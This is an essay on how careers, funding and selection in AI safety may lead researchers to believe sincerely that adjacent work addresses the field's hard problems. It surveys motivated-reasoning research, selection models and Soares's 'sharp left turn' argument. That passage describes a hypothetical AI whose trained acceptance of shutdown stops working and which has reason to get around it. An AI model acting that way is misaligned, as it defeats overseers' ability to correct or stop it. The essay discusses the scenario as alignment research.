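# How careers in AI safety can distort beliefs about which work matters

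## The claim and its background

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. People work on it in AI companies, universities, non-profits and government institutes, and some people in the field suspect that these careers distort beliefs about which work matters. For example, someone who wants to reduce the danger might take a job only loosely connected to the hardest problems, and later come to sincerely believe that the job addresses them.

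Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former alignment researcher, stated this worry on 22 November 2025 in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, written under the name tsvibt. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably do what its designers or users want, even when the system is far more capable than they are. He addressed people who hope to solve it for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can). He told them to expect less funding, fewer research posts, mentors and collaborators, and much harder problems than they would find elsewhere. He wanted anyone put off by this to feel free to walk away. He wrote that it is much better to say to oneself "I don't want to pay that really high price" than to take an "adjacent-adjacent job" and contort oneself into believing that it addresses the hard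 parts.

Adjacent work is linked to AI safety by its topic, employer or title, but does not address the hard parts. An "adjacent-adjacent" job is one step further removed. The contortion is a case of motivated reasoning, in which what a person wants to be true affects how she seeks and weighs evidence, usually without her noticing. Benson-Tilsen thinks it is unhealthy and useless, and that it "pollutes the epistemic commons". These commons are the claims, labels, expert judgements and norms that a community shares and that each member can improve or degrade.

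Benson-Tilsen has a mathematics degree and joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations working on alignment, in June 2017, according to Foresight Institute's *Tsvi Benson-Tilsen*. After seven years there he co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes heritable genetic changes to make people more intelligent, partly in the hope that smarter people could solve alignment. He explains the plan in a podcast interview, Doom Debates' *Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies* (2025). He describes his advice as "without evidence or justification" and says it is not a consensus view. He says his only credentials are about a decade of trying to solve the problem and some mentoring. He also has an incentive of the kind he warns about, though this doesn't refute him. He raises money for the genomics project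 on the funding site Manifund, and the project looks more attractive the more hopeless alignment research looks.

### What the hard parts might be

The hard parts are the problems that someone must solve before very capable AI can be safe. Researchers disagree about which problems these are. Nate Soares, who led MIRI at the time, gives one account in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects an AI's abilities to generalise to situations unlike its training better than its alignment does.

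His analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever passed on genes, and it produced ancestors with hunger and sexual desire, which served that end well enough while nobody could reason about genes. Humans later became clever enough to do physics, build rockets and understand what selection had favoured, but they did not adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms. Their abilities still worked in this new world, even though their desires no longer fit the spread of genes as they once had.

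Soares then imagines an AI team, OpenMind, that trains systems in video games and simulations. The systems pursue objectives that the operators describe in English, let certain characters remove them from a game, learn not to strip-mine in Minecraft, and answer moral questions correctly. The team concludes that alignment is easy. Then one system begins to reason well far outside anything in its training, which Soares calls the "sharp left turn". The training that made it accept shutdown stops working, while its reasoning keeps improving. Soares argues that a system can learn the same lessons about accurate thinking from many different tasks, because the same logic underlies them all, but nothing comparable pulls its goals toward the ones its designers intended. He adds that since shutdown gets in the way of almost any goal, a capable system has a reason to get around whatever made it compliant.

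OpenMind's good results are the uncomfortable part of this story for anyone thinking about careers. If Soares is right, a researcher could spend years making models better behaved, see every measurement improve, and learn very little about whether she was making progress on the hard parts. Almost nothing in her experience would challenge her belief that the work was central.

Many researchers reject the account, and Soares says he is summarising his position there rather than arguing for it. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, reviews the dispute in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* and includes the opposite case, that alignment generalises further than abilities do. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike of Anthropic reports that the company's models became markedly more aligned over 2025. He sees the hard problem instead as overseeing models whose actions people can no longer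 understand. The sharp left turn may well be a crux for someone choosing a job, meaning that she would choose differently if it proved false.

Benson-Tilsen's own standard is severe. In the comments under his advice, he compared the field to ancient Greeks who want to reach the moon, an analogy he called "tacky". Most current alignment research is like drawing nicer sketches of the moon with the naked eye. Some interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside a neural network) is like learning to grind stone, which might eventually lead to telescopes and other lenses. By this standard, he would count much of the field as adjacent, including a good deal that Leike would count as central.

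### Critch's warning of 2018

The worry is older than Benson-Tilsen's post. On 12 May 2018, Rob Bensinger posted part of an email by the AI researcher Andrew Critch on LessWrong, a discussion site where much early writing on AI risk appeared. The post was titled *Critch on career advice for junior AI-x-risk-concerned researchers*. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, meaning human extinction or something comparably final.) Some people were then advising newcomers who cared about safety to go into capabilities research, which makes AI systems more able whether or not it makes them safer, so that they would at least be around to help make the technology safe.

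Critch set aside two obvious objections, that the newcomers might speed up AI and that they might fail to change their employers' culture. He feared they would feel pressure to start "pretending to themselves, or to others" that their work was relevant to safety. Companies and departments would fill with people who cared about safety, and everyone would take comfort from their presence, but the relevant research would still not get done.

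Critch wrote that he had seen this among environmentalists. Some researchers who care about climate change study the roots of a more or less arbitrarily chosen tree and regard this as work on the problem, although their findings are unlikely to lead to anything that would help the climate. When Critch asked how such work would help, he got either a vague feeling of relevance or a chain of maybes, in which this might help with that, which might help with something else, which might help with climate change. Other climate scientists seemed to have at least roughly estimated their own chance of soon discovering a bacterium that could safely scrub excess carbon from the atmosphere. Critch thought this was much better because, although their chance may be tiny, they have a theory of change, a series of steps by which the work is supposed to lead to a better outcome, and they have asked how likely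 those steps are to work. He drew the same contrast among political scientists worried about nuclear war, some of whom were generalising an edge case of a voting theorem that they expected nobody ever to use.

This evidence is anecdotal, though Critch did ask people about their work before judging it. A feeble answer shows that someone lacks a theory of change, but it shows much less about why they believe their work matters, since a botanist may never have thought the question through.

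Critch objected to the general advice and the rationalising it invites, not to root research itself. He wrote that society may well want to fund such research, as long as everyone understands that the money pays for intellectual freedom and development and won't prevent climate change. He made an exception for beginners, who can sensibly use general AI research to build skills. He urged them to justify a project by what it teaches them about safety, not by what it contributes to safety. He also told individual readers that he did not want to discourage them from capabilities research.

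The first commenter under the post doubted that the line between capabilities and safety is so clean. A system that has to learn human values from examples would need machine learning to work with less data, though research toward that goal looks like plain capabilities work. Without that improvement, developers in a race might be tempted to cut corners. Because the line is unclear, people can honestly disagree about whether a job is relevant to safety, and a person can also fool herself about it.

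Soares made a complaint similar to Critch's in a 2022 follow-up to his essay. He wrote that most newcomers to alignment pursue research that has little overlap with the hard parts, and that a few do capabilities work to "stay near the action". He also described the people whose plans he criticised as virtuous and admitted that he probably misunderstood some of the plans.

### Five people with the same job

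Suppose five people at one company, whose CVs look identical, all test whether a chatbot gives good answers to moral questions. If Soares is right, their work does not address the hard parts of AI safety.

Ruth openly acknowledges this. She likes the team and thinks the tests do some good, but she tells anyone who asks that the hard parts are elsewhere. None of Benson-Tilsen's complaint applies to her.

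Tom believes what Ruth believes and tells funders the opposite. He is lying, and his own picture of the world remains accurate.

Priya sincerely but mistakenly believes that the tests address the hard parts. She may have examined the argument carefully and missed a flaw. Or she may have deferred to others, adopting their belief without checking their reasons. Everyone defers on most questions because they lack the time to check, and *Tools for deferring gracefully* lists a false impression that a question is settled as one of the dangers. Priya would have made the same mistake if she had worked somewhere else.

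Karl arrived with Ruth's view. Over two years it faded, though no new finding accounts for the change. He read friendly arguments generously and looked for flaws in hostile ones, but he never decided to deceive anyone. Benson-Tilsen describes this case.

Inés held the belief before she had heard of the company, and the company hired her partly for that reason. Her view never moved. If an employer hires enough people like her, its staff will agree that the work is central without anyone having changed their mind, which is a selection effect: a pattern produced by who enters, stays and is funded. (John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, has put much of the field's drift toward easier problems down to selection.)

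If asked whether the job addresses the hard parts, four of the five would say yes, and three of those four would mean it. Karl and Priya differ in what each would believe if salary, friends and self-respect did not depend on the answer, which nobody can observe directly. Karl would have this problem even if his belief were true. If Soares turned out to be wrong and moral testing were central after all, Karl would be right only by luck, because he would have reached the same conclusion either way.

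Critch's phrase about pretending to oneself or to others covers both Karl and Tom, while Benson-Tilsen's covers only Karl. Real people are also more mixed than these five. Someone hired for a belief, as Inés was, may later have a lot to lose by giving it up, so that the job starts to sustain a belief it did not create.

### Four claims in one

Benson-Tilsen's short passage packs together several claims, and each can be true or false:

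- Jobs in AI safety reward people for believing that adjacent work addresses the hard parts.
- Those rewards change what people believe.
- The change harms the person or the work.
- The change harms what the community knows.

Benson-Tilsen argues that important problems tend to be illegible, meaning that funders, employers and managers can't easily see their importance or any progress on them, so money and jobs go to other problems. The result is that people work on what is easy to make progress on instead of what is important. This is called streetlighting, after the drunk who looks for his lost keys under the lamp because the light is better there. These rewards give people a reason to do adjacent work, but not to believe that it matters, since Ruth earns the same salary as Karl. To benefit from the belief itself, people need some further incentive, such as a grant form on which they must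 explain how the project reduces the risk of catastrophe, or the wish to think well of their own working lives.

Whether rewards change beliefs is a psychological question. Observing that a workforce is full of confident people can't answer it, because a company of people like Ines would look the same. Better evidence would come from following individuals over time, or from comparing people who saw the same arguments but had different amounts at stake. Neither Critch nor Benson-Tilsen offers such evidence.

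Being wrong about why a job is useful doesn't necessarily harm the work, because the job may still be useful. Benson-Tilsen makes a similar point in the comments, where he grants that some current research is good and that making AI risks legible to other people is arguably more important at present than alignment research proper, since it helps slow capabilities research. Karl's tests might be worth running on those grounds. His mistake is more likely to harm his later choices, because he has no reason to look for the hard parts if he thinks he is already working on them.

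The community's knowledge can suffer even when nobody's beliefs are distorted. Tom's lies and Priya's honest mistakes both mislead a funder who is counting how many people work on the hard parts, so a false count is poor evidence of self-deception. But Karl is harder to catch than Tom, because he will say the same thing to a friend in private, when he has nothing to gain.

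## What the field rewards and whom it keeps

Of all the organisations that employ people in AI safety, only companies can pay them in shares, and in November 2026 one company's shares made most of its staff rich. Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, joined the stock market on 19 November at $83 a share. The price closed that day at $97.17, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). (An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares to the public.)

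Anthropic employees held about 1.8 billion stock options, with an average exercise price of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion other share awards, according to company filings cited by Cameron (2026) in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*. Cameron values these holdings at close to a quarter of a trillion dollars at the offer price. Anthropic had around 5,300 employees at the end of September, and Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, puts the average holding at over $40 million. The earliest employees raise that average considerably. Cameron cites an outside estimate that up to 2,800 people hold more than $10 million and that 600 hold more than $100 million, so the median employee would have closer to $10 million. This wealth is on paper, and the figures cover all employees, including those who sell software as well as those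 who study alignment.

Ruth and Karl would both receive shares, just as they would both receive a salary, but the shares also give them a stake in the company's success. An employee who begins to suspect that the company should slow down, or that its safety work achieves little, has a financial reason to believe otherwise, because a large part of her savings is in its shares. The shares can also make it easier to leave. According to IANS's *Anthropic IPO creates over 5,000 of its employees millionaires* (2026), the company let staff other than the founders sell a limited part of their holdings from the first day, and someone with a few million dollars in the bank can afford to quit and work on whatever she likes.

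According to the same report, Anthropic had fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024. At least four in five of the present staff must therefore have joined in the 21 months before the September count. The job has had little time to change most employees' beliefs about safety, so the company's choice of whom to hire probably explains more of their shared views than working there does.

Some of the money may also reach people who never work there. Fore reports that the seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and Cameron puts each founder's fortune at over $20 billion, so the pledges come to more than $110 billion. If even a small part of that goes to AI safety, many researchers outside the companies will depend on grants from people who made their money at one of them.

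### Legible and illegible problems

People who award grants, fellowships and jobs have to decide which problems deserve them, and some problems are much easier to explain than others. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, the computer scientist Wei Dai (2025) calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can easily understand it. A chatbot that helps people build weapons is one example. Dai treats legibility as a spectrum and divides problems into legible and illegible only for convenience. A follow-up post, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, gives examples of illegible problems. They include whether AI systems will be competent enough at philosophy for people to rely on them in safety research, and the human tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good.

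Dai's main argument is that solving a legible problem brings forward the release of an AI system, because leaders are unlikely to release one while they can see that a serious problem remains unsolved. An earlier release leaves less time for the illegible problems that nobody in charge has noticed, so work on legible problems could even do harm. One commenter doubted that leaders hold back at all, and pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". If the commenter is right, solving legible problems does less to speed up release than Dai fears.

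This objection doesn't refute Dai's remark about careers. Problems that are illegible to leaders are also more likely to be illegible to researchers and funders, who then neglect them. Dai gives this only a sentence, but it is easy to see how it would work. A grant-maker can support only the applications she can follow. A student needs a supervisor who already understands the problem, and few will exist if nobody funded the previous generation to study it. A team leader who wants to hire has to tell her managers what the new person will produce by the end of the year. A commenter under *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* wrote that alignment work at AI companies will "almost by definition" concern legible problems, while allowing for exceptions. Dai also cites a philosopher who thought a list of such problems important but saw little appetite for them among AI researchers. These are impressions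 from people close to the field, and nobody has measured how common the pattern is.

Dai came to the idea after hearing that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. Dai had often said that more philosophers should do such work, but felt inexplicably bad at the news. On reflection, Dai realized that the wish had been for philosophers to work on illegible problems, and above all to make them legible to others. When a commenter replied that someone could do that from inside Anthropic by explaining the problems to its staff, Dai agreed and hoped that Carlsmith would.

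Another commenter raised a harder objection, that legibility may track importance fairly well and people may have neglected many illegible problems for good reason. A funder can't tell a deep problem that almost nobody understands from a confused idea that almost nobody can follow, because the two lead to very similar grant applications. A sensible funder who wants to avoid wasting money will therefore turn down both.

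Commercial interest may steer people too. Some in the field compare it to the American space programme, which took 4.4% of the federal budget at its peak. Landing a rocket on a chosen part of the moon takes much the same technology as hitting a chosen Soviet city, and an engineer could work on it for years while thinking only of the moon. Interpretability research might be similar, since it could reveal a hidden danger but could also show a company where its model is inefficient and how to build a stronger one. The designers of Hyena, a more efficient kind of language model, evaluated their designs on tests from interpretability research. If this is common, companies have a reason to support idealists whose safety research also improves the product.

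The comparison is suggestive at best. Research with a commercial use can still be useful for safety, just as the missiles did not stop anyone from reaching the moon. A company that wants interpretability research also doesn't need researchers to fool themselves, because it can hire people who already love the work.

### Alice and Bob

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth describes how a whole field could drift toward easy problems. He imagines two new graduates, Alice and Bob, who each get a place on a training programme or a short grant.

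Alice chooses to work on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when someone or something has tampered with the sensors people would use to check. After a few months she understands much better why this is hard, and she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere. She moves to technical governance, the technical side of regulating AI. If she had stayed, she might have burned out, or her funders might have noticed, also correctly, that she had nothing to show them.

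Bob chooses debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other so that a human judge can spot their mistakes. After the same few months he has small but tangible results. He feels that he is making progress, and his funders, who can see the results, fund him again.

Nobody here has lied or made a foolish decision. Funders can easily tell whether Bob is making progress, but they can hardly tell whether his work improves humanity's chances of survival, so they judge him by his progress. If the same thing happens to hundreds of people, most of those who remain will be working on problems where progress was easy, and they will be the people a newcomer meets. Alice could have told the newcomer why her problem is so hard, but she now works on something else.

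Wentworth points out that the model would work the same way if the easy problems were the right ones. It therefore gives no reason to think that Bob's work is unimportant. Wentworth does believe that most of the field is streetlighting, but he assumes this in the essay, refers readers elsewhere for the arguments, and apologises to the researchers he is describing. Someone who thinks debate is a promising approach to the hard parts can accept everything in the story about Alice and Bob and still be glad that Bob was funded.

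Wentworth also thinks that selection starts before anyone applies for a grant. He says most recruits have come through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and that these clubs attract fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates. He thinks few of them can start making progress on the hard parts, which he says takes roughly the ability and knowledge of a physics postdoc. Those who can't end up in Alice's position, and they leave the field or change topic. A later reviewer disputes his facts about the training programmes' participants.

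A special case of the model involves theories instead of people. The head of an AI company, whom Wentworth calls Sam, wants to win the race to AGI and also needs a safety strategy. He may want one for show, or he may be honestly worried but bad at noticing his own rationalisations. He meets two clever safety thinkers, Eliezer and Paul. Eliezer thinks alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing. Paul disagrees, and his view could, with some effort, be read as allowing a race in some circumstances. Sam adopts Paul's view as the company's official view. By the time it has spread through the staff, it is no longer Paul's view and is even more favourable to racing.

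Wentworth jokes that he chose the names "for no particular reason", but he presents the case as hypothetical and offers no evidence about any real company. The case is useful because it requires so little dishonesty. Paul believes what he always believed, and a researcher who joins later and finds Paul's view convincing may have thought about it carefully. But the company would have picked another theory if this one had implied that it should stop, so a new employee who treats the official view as a sign of what experts think is mostly learning what Sam wanted.

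### A hundred newcomers

An invented example shows how strong this kind of selection can be. Suppose a hundred people enter the field, fifty to work on a hard problem and fifty on an easy one. Each year, each person on the hard problem has a 30% chance of getting their funding renewed, and each person on the easy problem has an 80% chance. Anyone whose funding isn't renewed leaves. The table gives the average number who remain.

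| Years | On the hard problem | On the easy problem | Share on the easy problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 1 | 15 | 40 | 73% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 32 | 88% |
| 3 | 1.4 | 25.6 | 95% |

After *n* years, 50 × 0.3ⁿ people remain on the hard problem and 50 × 0.8ⁿ on the easy one, so the ratio of people on the easy problem to people on the hard one grows by a factor of about 2.7 every year. Even if the renewal chances were much closer, at 0.6 and 0.8, 70% of the people remaining after three years would be working on the easy problem.

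Suppose also that everyone originally picked the problem she thought more important. A survey at the start would have found the field evenly divided. Three years later, 95% of those left would sincerely say that the easy problem matters more. Like Inés, they would all have held the same view throughout, though an outsider might suppose that they had been persuaded or bought.

Real fields take in new people all the time, which weakens the effect across the whole field but not among its most senior members. If a hundred newcomers arrive every year, with the same split and the same renewal chances, the field settles at about 320 people, 78% of whom work on the easy problem. About 130 of them have had their funding renewed at least three times, and only two of those work on the hard problem. These veterans are the most likely to supervise students, review grant applications and tell outsiders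 what the field thinks. A newcomer who defers to them would hear almost nothing in favour of the hard problem.

In Wentworth's story Alice moves to another topic, but in a real field some people who lose their funding for the hard problem would switch to the easy one. The field would then tilt toward the easy problem even faster, and some of those who switched would probably start to feel that it had been the important one all along. Selection would then be only part of the explanation.

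### Honest laboratories that get worse

*The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) models this kind of process in more detail. It simulates 100 laboratories in which nobody cheats. Each lab has a power, *W*, which is its chance of detecting a real effect, and an effort, *e*, which it puts into avoiding false alarms. Effort takes time, so in each step a lab starts a new study with probability 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(*e*). A false hypothesis passes the lab's tests with probability *W* / (1 + (1 − *W*)*e*), which falls as effort rises. One new hypothesis in ten is true. Journals publish every positive result about a new hypothesis and no negative ones.

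The labs begin with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75. With these settings, a lab starts a study in 62.5% of steps, and 5% of false hypotheses pass its tests. If a lab cuts its effort to 15, it starts a study in 76.5% of steps, and 20% of false hypotheses pass. It therefore publishes about two and a half times as many papers, and about 69% of its published findings are false, compared with 36% at an effort of 75.

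In Smaldino and McElreath's model, one of the older labs closes after every step, and a lab with many publications founds a new one that inherits its methods with small random changes. When they held statistical power constant and let effort vary, effort fell and false findings increased. This happened without any lab deciding to lower its standards, because labs that happened to be less careful published more and so founded more new labs.

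They then tested whether having labs replicate one another's work would prevent this. A lab whose finding failed to replicate lost a hundred times what it had gained by publishing it. Effort still fell. When half of all studies were replications, it fell more slowly but eventually reached the minimum. This happens because some careless labs are lucky and never caught. Careful labs may do better on average, but those lucky labs get the highest scores and produce the most successors.

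Smaldino and McElreath also looked for signs of the process in real science. Using 44 reviews of published studies in the social and behavioural sciences between 1960 and 2011, they found that an average study had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect. That chance did not improve over the period, although statisticians had complained about the problem since the early 1960s. This fits the selection explanation, but scientists may also have knowingly run small studies to publish more papers. Smaldino and McElreath accept that the evidence can't separate these explanations.

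The simulation is about careless methods rather than the easy topics Wentworth complains about. Smaldino and McElreath come closest to Alice's case when they remark that people who pursue complex questions may end up without jobs if shallower work yields more publications. The simulation also ran for a million steps, or about ten thousand lifetimes of a lab, so it shows where selection leads but not how quickly a field only a few decades old would get there. And only publications count in the simulation, while real scientists also care about the importance of a topic and the respect of their colleagues, as Smaldino and McElreath emphasise.

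They observe that if a method helps people publish, groups who sincerely believe it also serves science will crowd out groups who doubt it. They also note that nearly all common misunderstandings of statistics make positive results more likely, and that misunderstandings that hurt careers are much rarer. In AI safety, a mistaken belief that fundable work addresses the hard parts of the problem would have the same advantage. Someone who wrongly dismisses her own fundable project as irrelevant is likely to give it up.

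### How drug companies changed cardiology

Selection by a funder with its own interests has had deadly results in medicine. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes the case of drugs for irregular heartbeats. Most heart attacks began with an irregular heartbeat, so it seemed plausible that suppressing irregular beats with drugs would prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown, the Harvard cardiologist who proposed this, was cautious. His group treated only high-risk patients and judged drugs by whether the patients lived. The researchers Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were more enthusiastic and judged drugs by whether they suppressed irregular beats. Their method took days or weeks, while Lown's took years and cost far more.

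Drug companies funded Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began to investigate more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth kept his funding, published a great deal, and chaired a conference on how the American drug regulator should evaluate such drugs. His way of measuring success gradually became standard, even among researchers whom no company paid. In 1989 a large randomised trial reported that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of death. By then the drugs were widely used, and estimates of the deaths they caused range from tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands.

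Holman and Bruner compared Morganroth's writing from 1978, before he worked with industry, with his writing from 1986 and found the same views on method. The companies didn't need to change his mind, because they had chosen him for views he already held. Many researchers with industry funding also took leading roles in the trial that exposed the danger, which they would have been unlikely to do if they had sold out.

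Holman and Bruner simulated 20 scientists to check that funding could bias a field without affecting anyone's judgement. Each scientist chooses between giving no drug, which succeeds 50% of the time, and giving a drug, which succeeds 45% of the time. But each has her own method of measuring success, and some methods make the drug look better. In each round she runs 50 to 100 trials of whichever option she thinks is better, then updates her belief correctly on her own results and those of her contacts. From time to time a scientist leaves, and a newcomer copies the method of an existing scientist, most often a productive one. A company pays for extra trials by anyone whose method favours the drug by more than a set margin.

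Even modest funding made the group less likely to settle on A, and more funding reduced the chance further. The company could have this effect only if the scientists used different methods, since otherwise it had nobody to select. Varied methods caused some mistakes even without a company. Holman and Bruner also added a public funder that supports the most productive scientists on merit. This increased the bias, because many scientists were productive only thanks to the company's money. Results improved when the public funder ignored the trials the company had paid for.

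The simulated company knows exactly how each scientist's method will turn out, which no real company does, but a simulated sponsor that has to learn by trial and error whom to fund can still mislead the field. A more important difference from AI safety is that cardiologists could run a trial and count the deaths. If the hard parts of AI safety concern systems much more capable than people, there may be no comparable trial until it is too late to act on the result.

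The same process can work through scientists' choice of questions. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) notes that scientists differ in their research questions as well as their methods, and that industrial selection can work even when everyone's methods are sound. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) applies the idea to technology companies and argues that the effects last because funded scientists publish more, win promotion and carry their outlook into senior positions. It also describes "industrial distraction", in which a company funds real and even important research that draws attention away from the harm its product does.

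Sam's choice of Paul's theory follows this pattern closely. To show that a real AI company had done the same, someone would need to find out what its safety researchers believed before it hired them, and what equally able people who never got an offer believed. Many alignment researchers have posted their opinions online for years, so someone could find out what some of them believed before they were hired.

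### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

Whether a funder can get more work on the hard parts by paying for it depends on how easily money moves scientists from one topic to another. The economist Kyle Myers studied this at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which sometimes sets aside $2–3 million for research on a narrow topic such as childhood brain tumours. *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019), a summary of the research, describes a comparison of scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH had asked for. Both effects faded after four to five years.

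Myers also estimated how much money it would take for a scientist to change direction. He inferred this from how much each competition offered, how far its topic was from a scientist's previous work, and whether the scientist applied. A scientist would have to expect roughly $4 million to change her research by 30%, which is much more than any common NIH grant. The published paper, *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), also finds that even a small change requires a lot of money, but adds that targeted grants may still be worthwhile because they attract more productive scientists.

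These sums are research budgets, so they aren't comparable to the shares held by Anthropic's staff, which are personal wealth. The scientists were also specialists with years of training. A graduate three months into a fellowship has far less to lose by switching, and Alice switches without being paid to. The findings therefore apply mainly to people who are well established in a line of work. If such people are expensive to move, a funder will usually find it cheaper to pick researchers who already do what it wants. That makes selection a more likely explanation for the state of a field than conversion. It also means that a few grants for hard problems won't do much to change a field already full of people who work on easy ones.

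The effect of targeted grants faded, and many scientists seem to have gone back to their earlier work. One might expect them to have stayed with the new topic if the grants had convinced them that it mattered more. Myers measured their publications and not their opinions, though, so perhaps they couldn't get more money for it. But it is at least possible to take money for a piece of work and do it properly without changing one's beliefs.

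### Where selection stops

Selection can explain why nearly everyone in a field agrees that fundable work is central, even if nobody has been dishonest. It can also explain why senior people agree more than junior ones. It can't explain why Karl's own view changed while he was in the job.

The two processes should have different effects. If only selection is at work, people who stay in a job will hold the same views in their fifth year as in their first, and the field's average opinion will shift because those who disagree have left. Exit interviews could show who left because they disagreed, and old blog posts and grant applications could show whether the people who stayed have changed their minds.

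Wentworth thinks selection is only part of the explanation. He says newcomers tend to turn away from hard problems, sometimes within seconds of first seeing one clearly, long before any funder can judge them.

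## How a job changes what its holder believes

During two years of testing a chatbot's answers to moral questions, Karl came to believe that his tests addressed the hard parts of AI safety. Psychologists and economists have studied this kind of change in belief since the 1950s, though mostly in experiments that lasted no more than an hour or two.

### A case that would persuade an outsider

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) gives the standard psychological account. It argues that people can't believe something merely because they want to. They try to be rational, and they draw the conclusion they want only if they can justify it well enough to persuade a "dispassionate observer". If they can't, they often have to accept the conclusion they didn't want. But wanting a conclusion affects which facts and rules they recall when they look for a justification. They recall ones that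 support it, and they don't notice that they would have recalled others if they had wanted a different conclusion.

Kunda and two colleagues led some participants to think that introversion was desirable and others to think that extraversion was. They then asked everyone to recall times when they had behaved in introverted or extraverted ways. Those who thought introversion was desirable recalled more introverted episodes and were more likely to recall one first. A companion experiment used people already known to be introverts or extraverts. Both groups described themselves as more extraverted when they believed that extraversion was an advantage, but the extraverts still rated themselves far above the introverts, because people's memories of their own behaviour limited how much their opinions of themselves changed.

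People can more easily believe what they want to when the evidence can be read in several ways. Kunda cites a study in which people were more likely to rate themselves above average on ambiguous traits than on clear ones. "Sensitive", for example, has several meanings, and most people can find one that suits them. The tendency shrank when the experimenters defined each trait specifically. "Addresses the hard parts of alignment" is at least as ambiguous as "sensitive", since leading researchers disagree about what the hard parts are. Karl can pick a respectable definition under which his tests qualify. He would find it much harder to believe that the chatbot's answers had improved if his own measurements showed them getting worse.

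Kunda also describes an experiment in which participants watched a recorded discussion among three people, one of whom they expected to date. They paid more attention to that person and remembered more about them. They also liked the person better than the other two and felt surer of their judgements. The extra attention did not cause the extra liking. Kunda suggests that the participants wanted to know what their date was really like, but also wanted their date to be nice. A new employee may be in a similar position. She studies her employer's research plans more closely than an outsider would, because she is about to spend years on them, and she ends up both better informed and more favourable. Her knowledge then makes her favourable opinion look better founded than it is.

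The information Karl gets at work could also explain his change of mind, even if his wishes played no part. His colleagues discuss the case for their work every day, and he seldom hears the case against it. An intern in the same office with no career at stake might have changed her mind just as much. Kunda recounts that critics in the 1970s could explain every supposed case of motivated reasoning in a similar way, by what people already believed and expected. To find out whether motive matters, an experimenter has to give people the same information and vary only what they stand to gain.

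### Learning one's side first

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer had pairs of participants negotiate the settlement of a lawsuit. Autor (2006) describes the design in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. In each pair, one participant played a motorcyclist suing a car driver for $100,000, and the other played the driver. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real case in Texas, and each knew that the other had read them. They then had half an hour to agree on a settlement. They bargained over real money, at $1 for every $10,000 in the case, and lost some of it in legal fees if they took too long.

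Before bargaining, each participant said what settlement would be fair from a neutral point of view. Each also guessed how much a judge who had read the same pages had awarded, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000 of the actual award, $30,560. Some participants learned which side they were on before they read the file. The others learned their side just before they bargained, after they had read the file and made their guesses.

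*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) reviews earlier experiments and reports the size of the effect in a sample of 94. When participants knew their side first, the gap between the two members' figures in each pair was about $25,500 wider for the judge's award and about $26,000 wider for the fair settlement. These are large differences in a case where the judge awarded about $30,000.

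The participants who read first had no side to favour when they made their guesses, so their smaller gap is unsurprising. But they also settled more often, even though by the time they bargained they had the same roles and the same money at stake as everyone else. The likely reason, according to Autor, is that people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made.

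Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment and found effects in the same direction but much smaller. According to Schwardmann and colleagues, the effect fell from 1.09 standard deviations to 0.65 for the fair settlement, and from 0.93 to 0.39 for the guess about the judge. Hippel and Hoeppner call their replication successful, although their own Bayesian analysis assigned most of the credibility to the hypothesis of no effect. The effect on beliefs therefore looks more robust than the effect on settlement. Hippel and Hoeppner also found that the way participants weighed the legal arguments explained the entire drop in settlements, which fits Kunda's account well.

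In *Bribing the Self*, Uri Gneezy and colleagues (2020) recruited 900 people online to advise a client on a choice between two assets, one of which paid the adviser a commission. Some advisers learned of the commission before they looked at the assets, and others learned of it afterwards. According to figures in Schwardmann and colleagues' review, the share of advisers who said the client would prefer the asset with the commission differed by 34 percentage points between the two groups. The advisers earned nothing for accurate answers, so some may have said this only to excuse their advice.

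Another experiment in the same review is harder to explain as lying. Among 99 participants, those offered a commission for recommending an asset were 17 percentage points more likely to choose it for themselves. Tom, who lies to funders about his work, would have recommended the bad asset for the commission but bought the good one himself.

In both the lawsuit and the commission experiment, the incentive did more harm when it came before the evidence. Kunda reports that the psychologist Philip Tetlock found timing also mattered for reducing bias. Participants who expected to have to justify their judgements to others were less biased, but only if they knew this before they saw the evidence.

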